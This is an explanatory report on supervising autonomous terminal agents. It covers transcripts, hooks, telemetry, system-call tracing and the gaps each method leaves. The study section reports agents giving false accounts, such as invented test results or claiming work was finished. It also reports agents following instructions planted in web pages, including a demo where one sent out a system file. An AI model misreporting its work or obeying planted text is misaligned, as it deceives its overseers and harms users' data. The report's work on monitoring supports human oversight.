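# Human Supervision of Autonomous Terminal Agents: Session Records, Approvals and the Limits of Watching

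## What a terminal agent is and what supervising one involves

A terminal agent is an AI system that pursues a task by issuing a series of commands on a computer, with little or no human input between them. The terminal is the text window in which a person types commands such as `ls` (list the files here), and the shell is the program that reads each line and starts whatever programs it names. Most terminal agents are sold as coding tools, but they can do other work too. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the AI company's guide to its own agent, lists writing documents, running builds and searching files among the agent's uses, along with anything else a person can do from the command line.

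The supervisor is the person responsible for watching, approving, stopping or reviewing what the agent does. This is usually whoever typed the instruction, but it may also be a colleague who reads the record a week later, or an administrator who set the rules beforehand and never sees the session. The supervisor has to answer for file changes that they did not make and may not have seen.

### The agent loop

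A terminal agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a large language model, which takes in and produces text but cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The harness is the ordinary program around it that carries out the model's requests and returns the results. Anthropic says of its own product, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

The two parts work in a cycle called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's agent, and other products follow much the same pattern. Suppose a developer types "the build fails, fix it", where the build is the process that turns source code into a working program.

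1. The harness assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the name of the current folder and the developer's request.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something. A call to Codex's shell tool gives the command and, if need be, the folder to run it in and a time limit.
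3. The harness checks the call against its rules. It may run the call, refuse it, or show a permission prompt, a request that the supervisor allow or refuse that one action.
4. If the call goes ahead, the harness hands the command to the shell, which starts the program.
5. The harness collects whatever text the program prints, together with its exit status (a number that signals success or failure), and adds both to the prompt.
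6. The model receives the longer prompt and produces the next tool call, or a closing message to the developer.

For the failing build, the agent might run the build on the first pass and get an error message. On later passes, it would search for the file named in the message, edit it, and run the build again.

*Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, divides each step among three layers of software: the model chooses an action, the harness checks and routes it, and the operating system runs the process. Nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool. Every action therefore passes through a single point, after the model requests it and before it runs, where software can record, hold or refuse it.

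Bolin uses the word "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's closing reply. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. A session is one continuous run of the agent and can include any number of turns. The prompt grows throughout the session, but every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once (its context window), so the harness eventually replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation can disappear in the process. A developer who typed "touch nothing outside this folder" at the start of a session cannot assume that the instruction is still part of the model's input hours later.

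### Built-in tools and the shell

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two types of tool that a harness provides for working with files. Built-in tools perform a fixed set of operations, such as reading a file, replacing a passage or searching for a word. The harness's own code carries out these operations, so it can identify which file each call will touch and apply rules by location, such as allowing writes inside the project folder and asking for approval anywhere else.

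The shell tool accepts any command. The harness passes the command on as a line of text, which starts a program that someone else wrote. Rules for the built-in tools do not constrain that program. The harness still needs the shell, because builds, tests and most other things developers want from an agent are programs that no built-in tool covers. Some designers now favour agents with a shell and little else.

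The text of a command is also an unreliable guide to its effect, meaning what the command changes or discloses. Zhong and colleagues point out that many commands can produce the same effect. For example, `rm`, `find -delete` and a line of Python can all delete a file. A command's effect can also vary with its arguments and the environment it runs in. For instance, `make` carries out whatever steps the project's own files list, and those may have changed since yesterday.

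An operating system normally gives a program the access rights of the account that started it, and any program it starts inherits them. An agent launched from a developer's terminal can therefore read the developer's private keys, delete family photographs or send a file across the network, unless something restricts it further, such as a sandbox (an enforced boundary on the files, network and programs it can reach). As Anthropic puts it, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

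A short instruction can start several processes. In an example from UT Austin, a user asks Codex to fix the handling of empty search queries and run the relevant checks. The terminal shows one interaction, but the operating system runs six shell processes, including a text search, two rounds of tests and a type checker, and any of these can start processes of its own.

Besides the shell, an agent can reach beyond the project folder through tools that users add to connect it to outside services. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox does not cover these tools, so each has to enforce its own limits. But an added tool at least has a stated purpose, unlike a shell.

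### Terminal agents in late 2026

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers by a maker of programming software, found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% daily. Claude Code led with 39% of developers, followed by GitHub Copilot (21%), Codex (16%), Cursor (12%), OpenCode (7%) and Google Antigravity (6%). Several of these also run inside code editors or on remote servers, so the shares include use outside the terminal. For the terminal, VibeTested's *Best terminal coding agent* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Aider. All but Claude Code are open source, so a supervisor with the skill can read how the harness runs a command and add recording code to it.

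Most unattended stretches are brief. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and that the longest 0.1% of turns ran for over 45 minutes at the start of January 2026. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, jellyfishresearch used its own collection of Claude Code usage data and found that the top 0.1% of agents ran for more than an hour.

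Some individual runs last much longer. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed an overnight run in which Claude Code agents built eleven features of a phone app in 14.6 hours. One session acted as manager, approving each agent's plan, starting two automated reviewers, and merging the finished feature before beginning the next. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which Codex, with full access, worked for about 25 hours without interruption and produced about 30,000 lines of code. These are enthusiasts' runs and aren't typical, but interest in giving agents bigger tasks is widespread. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that in May 2026 more than 70% of Codex users gave it at least one task that would take a person over an hour.

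The default settings have moved in the same direction. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most paid plans have started in auto mode, in which an automated check allows or blocks actions instead of the user approving each one by hand (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Users who want to decide for themselves have to switch modes. Even people who want to keep up with their agents would struggle with the volume of output. By August, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues calculate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

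### Observation and control

Supervising an agent involves observation, which is learning what it is doing or has done, and control, which is being able to prevent, stop or reverse its actions. Either can exist without the other. A developer may see that an agent has deleted files but be unable to recover them, and a sandbox may block a write without anyone knowing.

Zhong and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between an information gap and a control gap. The information gap is that neither the user nor the agent can reliably tell what a command does to the files on the machine. The control gap is that the usual safeguards do not reliably prevent harm and do not provide for recovery from it. Better information does not automatically close the control gap, because even a perfect record of a deletion does not restore the deleted files.

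How much control a supervisor needs is open to argument. Anthropic holds that a supervisor can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can step in when it matters. That seems right, and it may be the only workable standard given how long modern sessions are. But it works only if the supervisor finds out in time that they may need to step in.

A supervisor can act at three points. Before an action, they can refuse it or set limits that apply automatically. Intervening at this point takes the least effort because there is nothing to repair yet. Claude Code, for example, has a manual mode that asks before file edits and shell commands, and a plan mode that proposes an approach without editing source files. Approving a plan settles less than it may seem to. UT Austin treats it as a separate checkpoint from accepting the result, and recommends deciding in advance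 what evidence acceptance will depend on.

The supervisor can interrupt an action while it runs. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the running tool call. If the supervisor types a correction instead, the model receives it only after the current calls have finished. Neither undoes what the command has already done.

Afterwards, the supervisor can read the record, inspect the changes, and accept or reverse them. Claude Code saves every message, tool call and result in a text file (a record like this, kept by the harness, is called a transcript). It also copies each file before the agent edits it, so that the user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic says these copies do not help with databases, deployments or other remote systems. If the agent discloses a password to a stranger, the disclosure cannot be reversed at all.

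### A build command that changes a file elsewhere

Suppose the project with the failing build is written in Rust, a programming language whose standard build tool is Cargo. The agent corrects the faulty line and runs `cargo build`. One of the outside packages the project depends on includes a build script, a small program that Cargo runs on the developer's machine before compiling the package. The script does its proper job and then adds a line to the shell's configuration file, which is in the developer's home folder, outside the project. The shell reads that file whenever a new terminal opens, so the added line will run with the developer's full rights even after the agent has stopped.

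The case is adapted from Zhong and colleagues, in whose version a malicious package also reads the user's SSH key, a secret file that proves the user's identity to other computers. The case does not depend on malice, because legitimate installers also edit shell configuration files so that the user can run the new program by name. A supervisor therefore could not sensibly treat every such edit as an attack.

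The supervisor could prevent the change by refusing `cargo build` at a permission prompt, but the task requires that command. To have good reason to refuse it, they would need to know beforehand what the build script contained, along with the build scripts of every other package in the project. Few people will read all that. The alternative is a rule that nothing may write outside the project without permission. This rule has to apply to the script as well as the agent, so a harness that checks only the text of commands cannot enforce it.

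While the build runs, the terminal shows the names of packages but not the files that their scripts write. The write takes a fraction of a second, so even a supervisor ready to press Escape would be too late unless some part of the system held the write, showed them its destination, and waited for an answer. If they learn of it a moment afterwards, they can stop the build, but the new line stays in the file.

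Later, the transcript will contain the command, its printed output and a successful exit status. The agent will finish by reporting that the build works, which is true. The model has no more information than the developer, because the harness returns only what the program printed. Comparing the project with its previous version will show only the corrected line, since the configuration file is not part of the project. To find the change to that file, the supervisor would need a record of what every process started by the command had written, or a comparison of the home folder before and after. They could then restore the file from an old copy, and if no terminal had opened in the meantime, they would need to do nothing more. If the script had also read the SSH key and sent it somewhere, they would have to replace the key on every machine that accepts it.

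## Recording at the terminal and inside the agent's program

Most records of an agent's work are made either at the terminal or in the harness. Software placed between the agent and the terminal can save whatever appears on the screen. Every tool call passes through the harness, which can keep its own record. Claude Code and Codex both save transcripts unless the user turns them off, so a supervisor usually has at least a transcript. But commands run in separate processes, and neither recorder captures what happens inside them.

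### Terminal wrappers

The simplest supervision wrapper (software that starts or surrounds an agent to record it) copies everything the agent prints. It does this by giving the agent a pseudo-terminal, a substitute terminal that the operating system provides. The agent uses one end as if it were an ordinary terminal window, and the wrapper reads and writes at the other. Redirecting the output to a file would not be enough, because programs can tell whether they are connected to a terminal, and many behave differently when they are not. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, Codex runs in a full-screen interface, which needs a terminal to draw on.

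1. The wrapper requests a pseudo-terminal and starts the agent as a child process (one that the wrapper itself launched), attached to the terminal-like end.
2. It switches the real terminal to raw mode, so that each key press arrives immediately and unaltered.
3. It passes what the person types to the agent, and what the agent prints to the real screen.
4. It saves a copy of the printed bytes, usually with the time at which each batch arrived.
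5. If the person resizes the window, it passes on the new size so that the agent can redraw. When the agent exits, it restores the terminal and closes the file.

The agent needs no changes for this, so one wrapper works with any product.

Terminal recording is decades older than AI agents. The Unix `script` command, from about 1980, saves a terminal session to a file. Later versions can also save the timing, and a companion program, `scriptreplay`, plays the session back at its original speed. ttyrec, from around 2000, put the timing and the output in one file. asciinema, begun in 2011, made recordings that people could share and replay in a web browser. By default these tools save what the screen shows and not the keys pressed, so they don't record a password typed at a prompt that hides it.

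A few small projects apply the idea to agents. *babysit* runs a command in a pseudo-terminal and saves its raw output to a log, with the start time and exit status in separate files. Its developer built it so that agents could monitor commands started by people, but it can wrap any shell command, including one that launches an agent. It can also run the command in the background and continue logging output that no screen displays.

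*thin-supervisor* runs the agent in tmux, a program that keeps terminal windows open in the background, instead of in a wrapper. By default, a second program reads 100 lines from that window every two seconds. It looks for progress reports that the agent has been told to print, runs tests to check them, and logs its own decisions. If the agent prints more than 100 lines in two seconds, the second program can miss some of the text. A wrapper that copies every byte avoids this problem.

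*AgentLog* starts the agent much as a wrapper would, but it records each file change in a local database. A developer can search for sessions that touched a particular file or see which session last changed each line. All three tools are still well short of version 1.0.

Unlike most other records, a terminal recording preserves what the supervisor saw. It shows each permission prompt as it appeared and how long it stayed on the screen before the supervisor answered. But it is tedious to search, because a full-screen program constantly redraws itself. The file is full of codes that move the cursor and change colours, and the same sentence may appear dozens of times or in fragments. Playing the recording back is easier, but a ten-hour session takes a long time to watch even at high speed.

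### Transcripts

Claude Code writes its transcripts as JSONL, a text format with one structured entry per line, and stores them in a folder for each project under `~/.claude/projects/`. Anthropic says anything passing through a tool goes into the transcript, including file contents, command output and pasted text. A transcript may also contain the standing instructions and tool definitions that the harness sent to the model.

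Claude Code deletes these files after 30 days by default. Users can change the period but cannot set it to zero, and sessions started or last continued in Anthropic's desktop app normally have no age limit. Willison (2025), a software developer with 379 MB of transcripts, called the deletion "nasty" and suggested a setting of 99,999 days, about 274 years. The 30-day default is long enough for resuming last week's work, but a fault may surface after the transcript has been deleted.

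Keeping transcripts longer increases the risk of exposing sensitive information. They are unencrypted, and only the operating system's file permissions protect them. If the agent reads a file of passwords, or a command prints a password, the transcript will contain it. Anthropic suggests a shorter retention period as one way to reduce the exposure. Users can also stop Claude Code from writing transcripts at all, with an environment variable or, for runs without an interactive screen, a command-line option. These settings don't affect the copies on Anthropic's servers, which Anthropic normally keeps for 30 days for commercial customers.

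Codex keeps its session files under `~/.codex/sessions/`. *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the format as also being JSONL, with a folder for each day and a timestamp on every line. The entries include messages, tool calls and, for each turn, a snapshot of the model and the approval and sandbox policies. A supervisor can use the snapshot to see which permissions applied when a command ran. But Codex does not write every internal event to disk, and its default mode keeps only what it treats as essential.

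Codex also has a history file, `history.jsonl`, which OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes as a local session transcript. The user can switch it off or cap its size. If the file exceeds the cap, Codex drops the oldest entries first. OpenAI gives no expiry period like Claude Code's 30 days. OpenAI's *Hooks* warns that the format of the transcripts can change, so software that reads them may need regular repair.

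Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing the Messy Middle* that Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, also leaves transcripts on the developer's machine. They compared agents' transcripts with the logs of a gateway, which forwards an agent's requests to a model and can choose which model answers. In a trace of 60 requests, the gateway's log listed MiniMax-M2.7 as the model for every request, while Claude Code's transcript listed Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code had recorded the model it requested, so a supervisor investigating a bad edit from the transcript alone would have blamed the wrong model.

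The gateway's log, however, captured only 91 of the 6,775 requests in the transcripts over 93 days, because the rest used subscription logins that did not go through it. Those figures come from 51 sessions in one small deployment, and the share captured would depend on how a team pays for its agents. They are still a good reason not to rely on a gateway alone to record requests.

### Hooks

A hook is a program that the harness runs automatically at a set point in the session. To record tool calls, a supervisor can attach one hook to `PreToolUse`, an event that occurs just before the harness runs a tool call, and another to `PostToolUse`, which occurs afterwards. Claude Code and Codex both use these names. Each time, the harness passes the hook a structured description of the event, and a recording hook needs to do little more than append it to a file. A `PreToolUse` hook can also refuse the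 call.

According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the description a hook receives contains the session's identifier, the current folder, the permission mode, the tool's name, its full input, and an identifier for the call. Anthropic's sample has no timestamp, so the recording program should add one. The description also gives the transcript's location, but the latest messages may be missing when a hook reads the transcript, because Claude Code writes the file with a slight delay.

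Hook logs are more selective than transcripts and easier to send elsewhere, but they have faults that a supervisor may not notice until they need the log. In Claude Code, `PostToolUse` runs only after calls that succeed. Failed calls trigger a separate event, `PostToolUseFailure`, so a recorder attached only to `PostToolUse` has no outcome for them. Codex runs `PostToolUse` even when a shell command ends with an error.

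A recording hook can also fail on its own. If it crashes in Claude Code, the tool call normally goes ahead unrecorded, though the supervisor can choose to have the failure block the call. Blocking seems too strict for ordinary work, since a full disk would then stop the agent, but it makes more sense where an unrecorded action would be worse than a delayed one. Codex runs a hook only after the user has reviewed and trusted it, and skips it if it has changed since, so correcting a typo in a hook's definition stops the recording until the user approves the new version.

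Coverage is also incomplete. As of May 2026, OpenAI said that Codex's hooks caught only simple shell calls, missed some made through a newer mechanism for running commands, and did not cover web searches. *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a later release, from August, that lets a hook run in the background while the agent continues. This keeps a slow recorder from delaying the agent, but the hook may write its "before" entry after the command has finished.

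### Exported telemetry

Both harnesses can also send events to another computer as they happen, using OpenTelemetry, a common standard for reporting what software is doing. An administrator can then collect events from many developers in one place and still have them if someone deletes the local files.

In Codex this export is off by default. When it is on, Codex reports events such as the start of a conversation, each request to the model, and the duration and success of each tool call, with a snippet of the tool's output. It also reports whether a tool call was approved or denied, and whether the decision came from the user or from the configuration. The source of the decision is valuable to record because a transcript of approved commands looks the same whether a person considered each one or a rule approved them all automatically. By default the export gives only the length of the user's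 prompts, not their text, so a reviewer may know that a command ran without knowing what the user had asked for.

Codex sends the events in batches and sends whatever remains when it shuts down, so a crash could lose the most recent ones. It ignores telemetry settings in a project's configuration file, so a downloaded project cannot redirect the export. Claude Code labels its events with an identifier for the user's prompt and passes the same identifier to its hooks. A supervisor who collects both can therefore match a hook entry to the telemetry for the prompt that led to it.

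### The build command in each record

In the build-command example, the agent runs `cargo build` and a package's build script adds a line to the shell's configuration file. A terminal recording in asciinema's style, cleaned of its cursor codes and with an invented package name, might contain:

```
[41.2, "o", "Running cargo build\r\n"]
[43.9, "o", "   Compiling textkit v0.3.1\r\n"]
[49.8, "o", "    Finished `dev` profile in 8.41s\r\n"]
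```

The number is the time in seconds since the recording started, and the letter "o" marks output. The transcript would have the tool call with the exact command, then a result with the same identifier and the printed text. Around them it would also have the developer's request and whatever explanation the model gave for running the build. A hook log of the same call, based on Anthropic's sample, would begin:

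```
{"logged_at": "2026-12-01T10:14:07Z",
 "hook_event_name": "PreToolUse", "session_id": "abc123",
 "cwd": "/home/user/my-project", "permission_mode": "default",
 "tool_name": "Bash", "tool_input": {"command": "cargo build"}}
```

A second entry with the result would follow about eight seconds later. If the agent were Codex, its telemetry would record a successful shell call of the same duration and part of the call's output.

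The configuration file does not appear in any of these, but they can still help a supervisor who finds the extra line by other means. The operating system records when a file last changed. If that time falls within the eight seconds between the two hook entries, the build is the most likely cause, which narrows the search from a day's work to one command. The match is only circumstantial, since another program may have been running at the same time, and any later edit to the file replaces the recorded time.

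### Gaps in the records

The build script's edit is missing because the harness receives only what the command printed. A terminal wrapper may record even less of this output, since the harness sometimes displays only the first few lines of a long result. If a script changes forty files and prints "done", both the recording and the transcript contain only that word. Recording the script's other effects requires help from the operating system.

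Claude Code's `FileChanged` event is a partial remedy. It occurs after a watched file changes on disk, whichever program changed it. It cannot block the change, and the supervisor has to name the files in advance. It suits a settings or password file that should rarely change, but is less help with a build script that could write anywhere.

Output can also be lost before it reaches a recorder. Agents often shorten it, for instance by running `cargo build 2>&1 | tail -5`, which keeps only the last five lines, so a warning on an earlier line is never recorded. The harness may cut the result further. OpenAI's *示例配置* includes a setting that limits how many tokens (units of text, each about a short word) Codex stores for each tool output, with 12,000 as the example. A supervisor who needs full build logs can have the build tool write them to a file.

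The screen and the transcript can differ even when both recorders work properly. In Claude Code, a hook can replace the model's text as it appears on screen, for example to hide a secret key, while the transcript keeps the original. A terminal recording of that session shows what the supervisor read but not the text that the hook replaced.

When a harness condenses the context, its summary may drop an early instruction that remains in the transcript. A reader who finds the instruction there could reasonably conclude that the agent ignored it, when the model had stopped receiving it hours before the offending command. Codex saves its summaries in the session file, so the reader can check. Another harness, Intendant, saves the complete set of messages sent to the model on every turn, along with the reply, the commands and their output, according to its documentation, *Session Logging*. These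 records use a lot of disk space because each turn repeats much of the last, but they show what the model had received at any point.

Subagents, which the main agent starts to handle part of a task, also complicate the record. The main agent's screen may show little of their work beyond a closing report. In Claude Code, hooks from the user's settings also run inside subagents, and each entry identifies the subagent it came from. Codex gives subagent hooks the parent session's identifier, so commands from several agents can appear under the same identifier. If two of them edited the same file, the log may not show which agent made which edit.

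A terminal wrapper records only the sessions that someone starts through it. A developer can make the wrapper start automatically by redefining the `claude` command in their shell, but an agent started from a code editor or by a scheduled job may not use that definition. Hooks are more dependable because Claude Code runs them in the terminal, in editors, in its desktop app and in the cloud. However, cloud sessions do not read the settings file in the user's home folder, so a recording hook has to be defined elsewhere to run in them, and saving it with the project can achieve this. Administrators can also install hooks centrally, and individual users cannot disable these.

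| Method | What it records | What it misses |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Terminal wrapper | Everything the screen showed, with times, including permission prompts | Output the harness did not display; most subagent work; effects that print nothing; sessions started another way |
| Transcript | Messages, tool calls and their results, with the reasons the model gave | Output cut short before storage; effects inside scripts; in some setups, which model really answered; sessions past the retention period |
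| Hook log | The exact input of each tool call, the folder and the permission mode, before and after it runs | Calls the hooks do not cover; anything that happens while a hook is broken or awaiting trust; effects inside scripts |
| Exported telemetry | Times, success or failure, and who or what approved each call, stored on another machine | Full output and, by default in Codex, the text of prompts; possibly the last events before a crash; effects inside scripts |

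## Recording what commands change on the machine

A transcript contains each command and its output, but not what the command changed. This is a large omission, because terminal agents do much of their work through commands. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the shell accounted for 53% to 80% of tool calls on Terminal Bench, a set of test tasks for the command line. To record the changes, a supervisor has to monitor the operating system, which every program must use to open a file, start another program or reach the network.

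### Why the text of a command does not reveal its effects

A command's effect depends on its wording, the code it starts and the state of the machine, as in the earlier examples of `make` and `cargo build`. A longer command isn't necessarily clearer. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace a word in one file, it put the edit in a script that checked whether the file existed, made the change, and then searched for both the old and new words.

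A single command can also do far more than it seems to, or less. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran agents in an isolated virtual machine and recorded their activity at the operating-system level. In one session, the agent was checking a bibliography for invented references. The transcript lists the lookup of seven titles in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications, as a single action, but the system record shows 35 connections. The agent then ran a script to search Google Scholar, but the script contacted no website because a component it needed was missing.

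Zhong and colleagues tested whether agents would notice the harmful effects of commands. They set up 11 small projects, each with a routine command that also did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. In three projects, the damage was visible in one short script, while in the others a chain of scripts or a compiled program hid it. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each let the damage happen in ten projects and stopped to ask the user in the eleventh. Codex asked every time, but only because its sandbox had blocked the command, and it did not mention the damage when it asked.

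The researchers also ran Claude Code on YoloFS, an experimental filesystem they built that listed the changed files after each command. With that list and a way to undo changes, the agent recognised and reversed the damage in eight of the 11 projects. Both conditions used the same model, so much of the original failure came from missing information.

### A study of 290 reports of file misuse

The same paper contains a study of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports came from GitHub issues (205), social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. Claude Code was the subject of 97 reports, Codex of 61 and Cursor of 37, and the rest concerned ten other products.

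The researchers sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits that demonstrated a way to cause harm, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated effect. To label the causes and consequences, they read 100 reports by hand and defined the categories. An agent then labelled all 290. The researchers checked its labels against their own for those 100, reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

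The causes fall under three roles, and a report can count towards more than one.

- **The harness (218 reports).** In 147, a safeguard failed. Filters on the text of commands were one weak point. In 130, a fixed policy was too permissive for the task, or so restrictive that users turned it off.
- **The model (168 reports).** It took an action that did not match the user's intention in 130, and failed to follow an explicit instruction in 56. In 28 of those 56, the instruction had dropped out of the model's context during a long session. In 21, the model followed instructions that an attacker had planted in a file or web page.
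- **The user (105 reports).** In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the user approved an action from a prompt that gave too little information to judge it.

The harness's lead may be partly due to where the reports came from. Most came from GitHub issues, where people complain about a product's software, so the collection will tend to contain many harness faults.

The researchers examined consequences only for the 207 incidents and exploits. Writes, such as overwriting a source file, made up 44% of these cases, deletions 39%, and leaks of secrets 17%. In 42% of cases, the harm reached files outside the project.

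In reports that made the agent's reaction clear, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a separate study of user reports, found that agents misstated what they had done in 10.3% of its reports and the condition of the local machine in 3.2%. In one report, an agent said it had finished the work, but the user found that it had left one of 15 files unchanged. An agent's closing message is therefore weak evidence of what happened to the files.

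Of the cases where the chances of recovery were known, 40% involved permanent loss, either of everything affected (23%) or of part of it (17%). Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse.

These percentages cover only published incidents, so a supervisor cannot use them to estimate how often an ordinary session goes wrong. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the cases where this was known, but awareness figures are especially likely to mislead because people seldom report harm they never noticed.

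The study bases its information gap on the agents that carried on unaware and the users who approved commands without knowing their effects. It bases its control gap on the safeguards that failed and the losses that nobody could reverse. The figures also suggest that the gaps are separate problems. If most users noticed at once and 40% of losses were still permanent, many people must have known what they had lost and been unable to recover it. Recording below the agent addresses only the information gap.

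### Process trees and system calls

Programs can reach the disk and the network only through requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. These requests are known as system calls. A recorder placed in the kernel covers build tools and scripts as well as the agent, and it does not rely on reports from the harness.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reduces a program's interactions with the kernel to six operations. A process can fork (create a copy of itself), exec (replace its current program with another) and exit. It can also read, write and rename files. A recorder that tracks the first three can build a process tree, which shows which program started which. In the build-command example, the tree would run from the harness to a shell, then to Cargo, and then to the package's build script. Recording the file operations links each process to the files it used.

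Linux offers several ways to record system calls. The `strace` program follows a chosen process and its descendants. The Linux audit system writes an entry for every call that matches the administrator's rules. A newer facility, eBPF, lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, which checks that they are safe and then runs them whenever a chosen event occurs. For the build command, a simplified trace with invented process numbers might contain:

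```
10:14:07.3  4101  exec  cargo build           started by 4090 (bash)
10:14:12.6  4188  exec  build-script-build    started by 4101 (cargo)
10:14:12.7  4188  open  /home/user/.bashrc    for appending
10:14:12.8  4188  exit  0
```

The third entry records the edit to the shell's configuration file, which did not appear in the terminal recording, the transcript or the hook log. It shows the supervisor which file was edited, when, and by which program. It does not show the added line, because this kind of trace records that a process opened a file for writing but not the text it wrote. To find the line, the supervisor would need an earlier copy of the file for comparison.

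A fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, at least shows whether the contents have changed. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant that logs a fingerprint of every file each of the agent's actions read or wrote. The assistant also marks any step whose record reached a size limit, so a reader knows the entry is incomplete. But the log covers only the working folder, so it would miss a change to the shell's configuration file, which is stored elsewhere.

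The main practical difficulty is that a busy program can make system calls faster than a recorder can store them. Bühler and colleagues therefore left out frequent calls that did not name a file, program or host. *Ellipsis* (2022) tested the Linux audit system on the control software of a small drone. The system kept every event when the control task ran 100 times a second but lost some at 200 and above because its buffer filled up. A large build also produces events in bursts, so a supervisor who relies on the audit system should check its count of lost events.

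Recording seems to slow agents only modestly. Bühler and colleagues ran each of 12 combinations of model and task ten times with recording and ten times without, and found no significant difference in run time for any of them. But run times varied so much that the test could have detected only a large effect.

### Snapshots and file-change notices

A supervisor who does not want to trace system calls can compare the files before and after a command. This is simple and shows the actual text that changed, but it gives only the net result. If a script creates a file, sends it somewhere and deletes it, the comparison will not show the file. The comparison also does not identify the program that made a change, which might be the agent, the build script or the supervisor's text editor.

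A comparison also covers only the files that someone chose to include. Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of source code, leaves out files outside the project and files the user has told it to ignore. Zhong and colleagues note that the ignored files are often the sensitive ones. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's own copies of files cover only edits made with the agent's file-editing tools, so they omit changes made by shell commands and usually those made by subagents. A snapshot of the whole home folder would catch the build script's edit, but it would have to scan every file in the folder.

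File-change notices are quicker. On Linux, a program can ask the kernel to notify it whenever something changes in a particular folder, using a facility called inotify. A watch on the home folder would produce a notice for the shell's configuration file within moments of the edit. The Linux manual's *inotify(7)* page lists several limits on such notices:

- A notice does not identify the process or user that caused the change.
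- A watch on a folder does not extend to its subfolders, each of which needs its own. If a command creates a subfolder and fills it quickly, the files may be there before the watch is.
- The kernel drops notices when the queue is full, although it adds a marker to say that this has happened. It also merges identical notices that follow one another, so they cannot serve as a count of changes.
- Changes that another computer makes on a shared network drive produce no notice, and neither do changes that a program makes by mapping a file into its memory.

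File-change notices, like Claude Code's `FileChanged` event, work best on a few files that should rarely change. For the build command, a notice would again show only that a file changed around the time the command ran, whereas the system-call trace identifies the process that changed it.

### AgentSight: linking commands to the model's requests

A trace of system calls can show that the build script edited the file, but not why the agent was running a build. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this separation between an agent's stated intentions and its low-level actions the "semantic gap". The paper's tool tries to close the gap by recording both and matching them.

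AgentSight collects two streams of events through eBPF. The intent stream contains the harness's prompts to the model and the model's replies. This traffic is encrypted on the network, so AgentSight copies it inside the agent's process, at the functions that encrypt outgoing text and decrypt incoming text. The action stream contains kernel events, such as program starts, file opens and network connections. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes that did not descend from the agent.

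The tool then links the streams using three signals:

1. Process lineage connects an action to the agent through the process tree, however many programs lie between them.
2. Temporal proximity connects an action to a reply from the model that arrived just before it. The window is 100 to 500 milliseconds.
3. Argument matching looks for file names, web addresses or commands from the model's reply in the arguments of later system calls.

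In the build example, the model's reply would contain `cargo build`, and a process with those arguments would start a fraction of a second later, so both time and arguments would connect the reply to Cargo. The build script would start five seconds later, and the reply doesn't name it, so only lineage would connect the two. If the harness had shown a permission prompt and the supervisor had taken twenty seconds to answer, Cargo would also have started outside the time window.

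Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with and without the tool. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison in *AgentLoupe*, using a newer version of Claude Code, their own versions of the tasks and five runs of each.

| Task | Time without AgentSight | Time with AgentSight | Slowdown | Slowdown measured by Bao and colleagues |
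| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The average slowdown in the original test was 2.9%. With so few runs, the differences between tasks may be chance, but two groups found that the slowdown was small. Few people would notice an extra four seconds in a two-minute task.

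Zheng and colleagues tested whether the linked record was useful by asking an agent to download and build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden message. The agent followed the message and sent an outside server a system file listing the machine's user accounts. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which ran from the first visit to the page through the final transfer. A second language model read the merged record and concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its task.

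A person could also read 37 events in a few minutes, but could hardly read 521 that quickly. However, this was a single demonstration on an attack the researchers had set up, so it does not show how often the second model would raise a false alarm on ordinary work. The record can also be long even after merging. When six Claude Code subagents worked together on a repository, 3,153 events remained.

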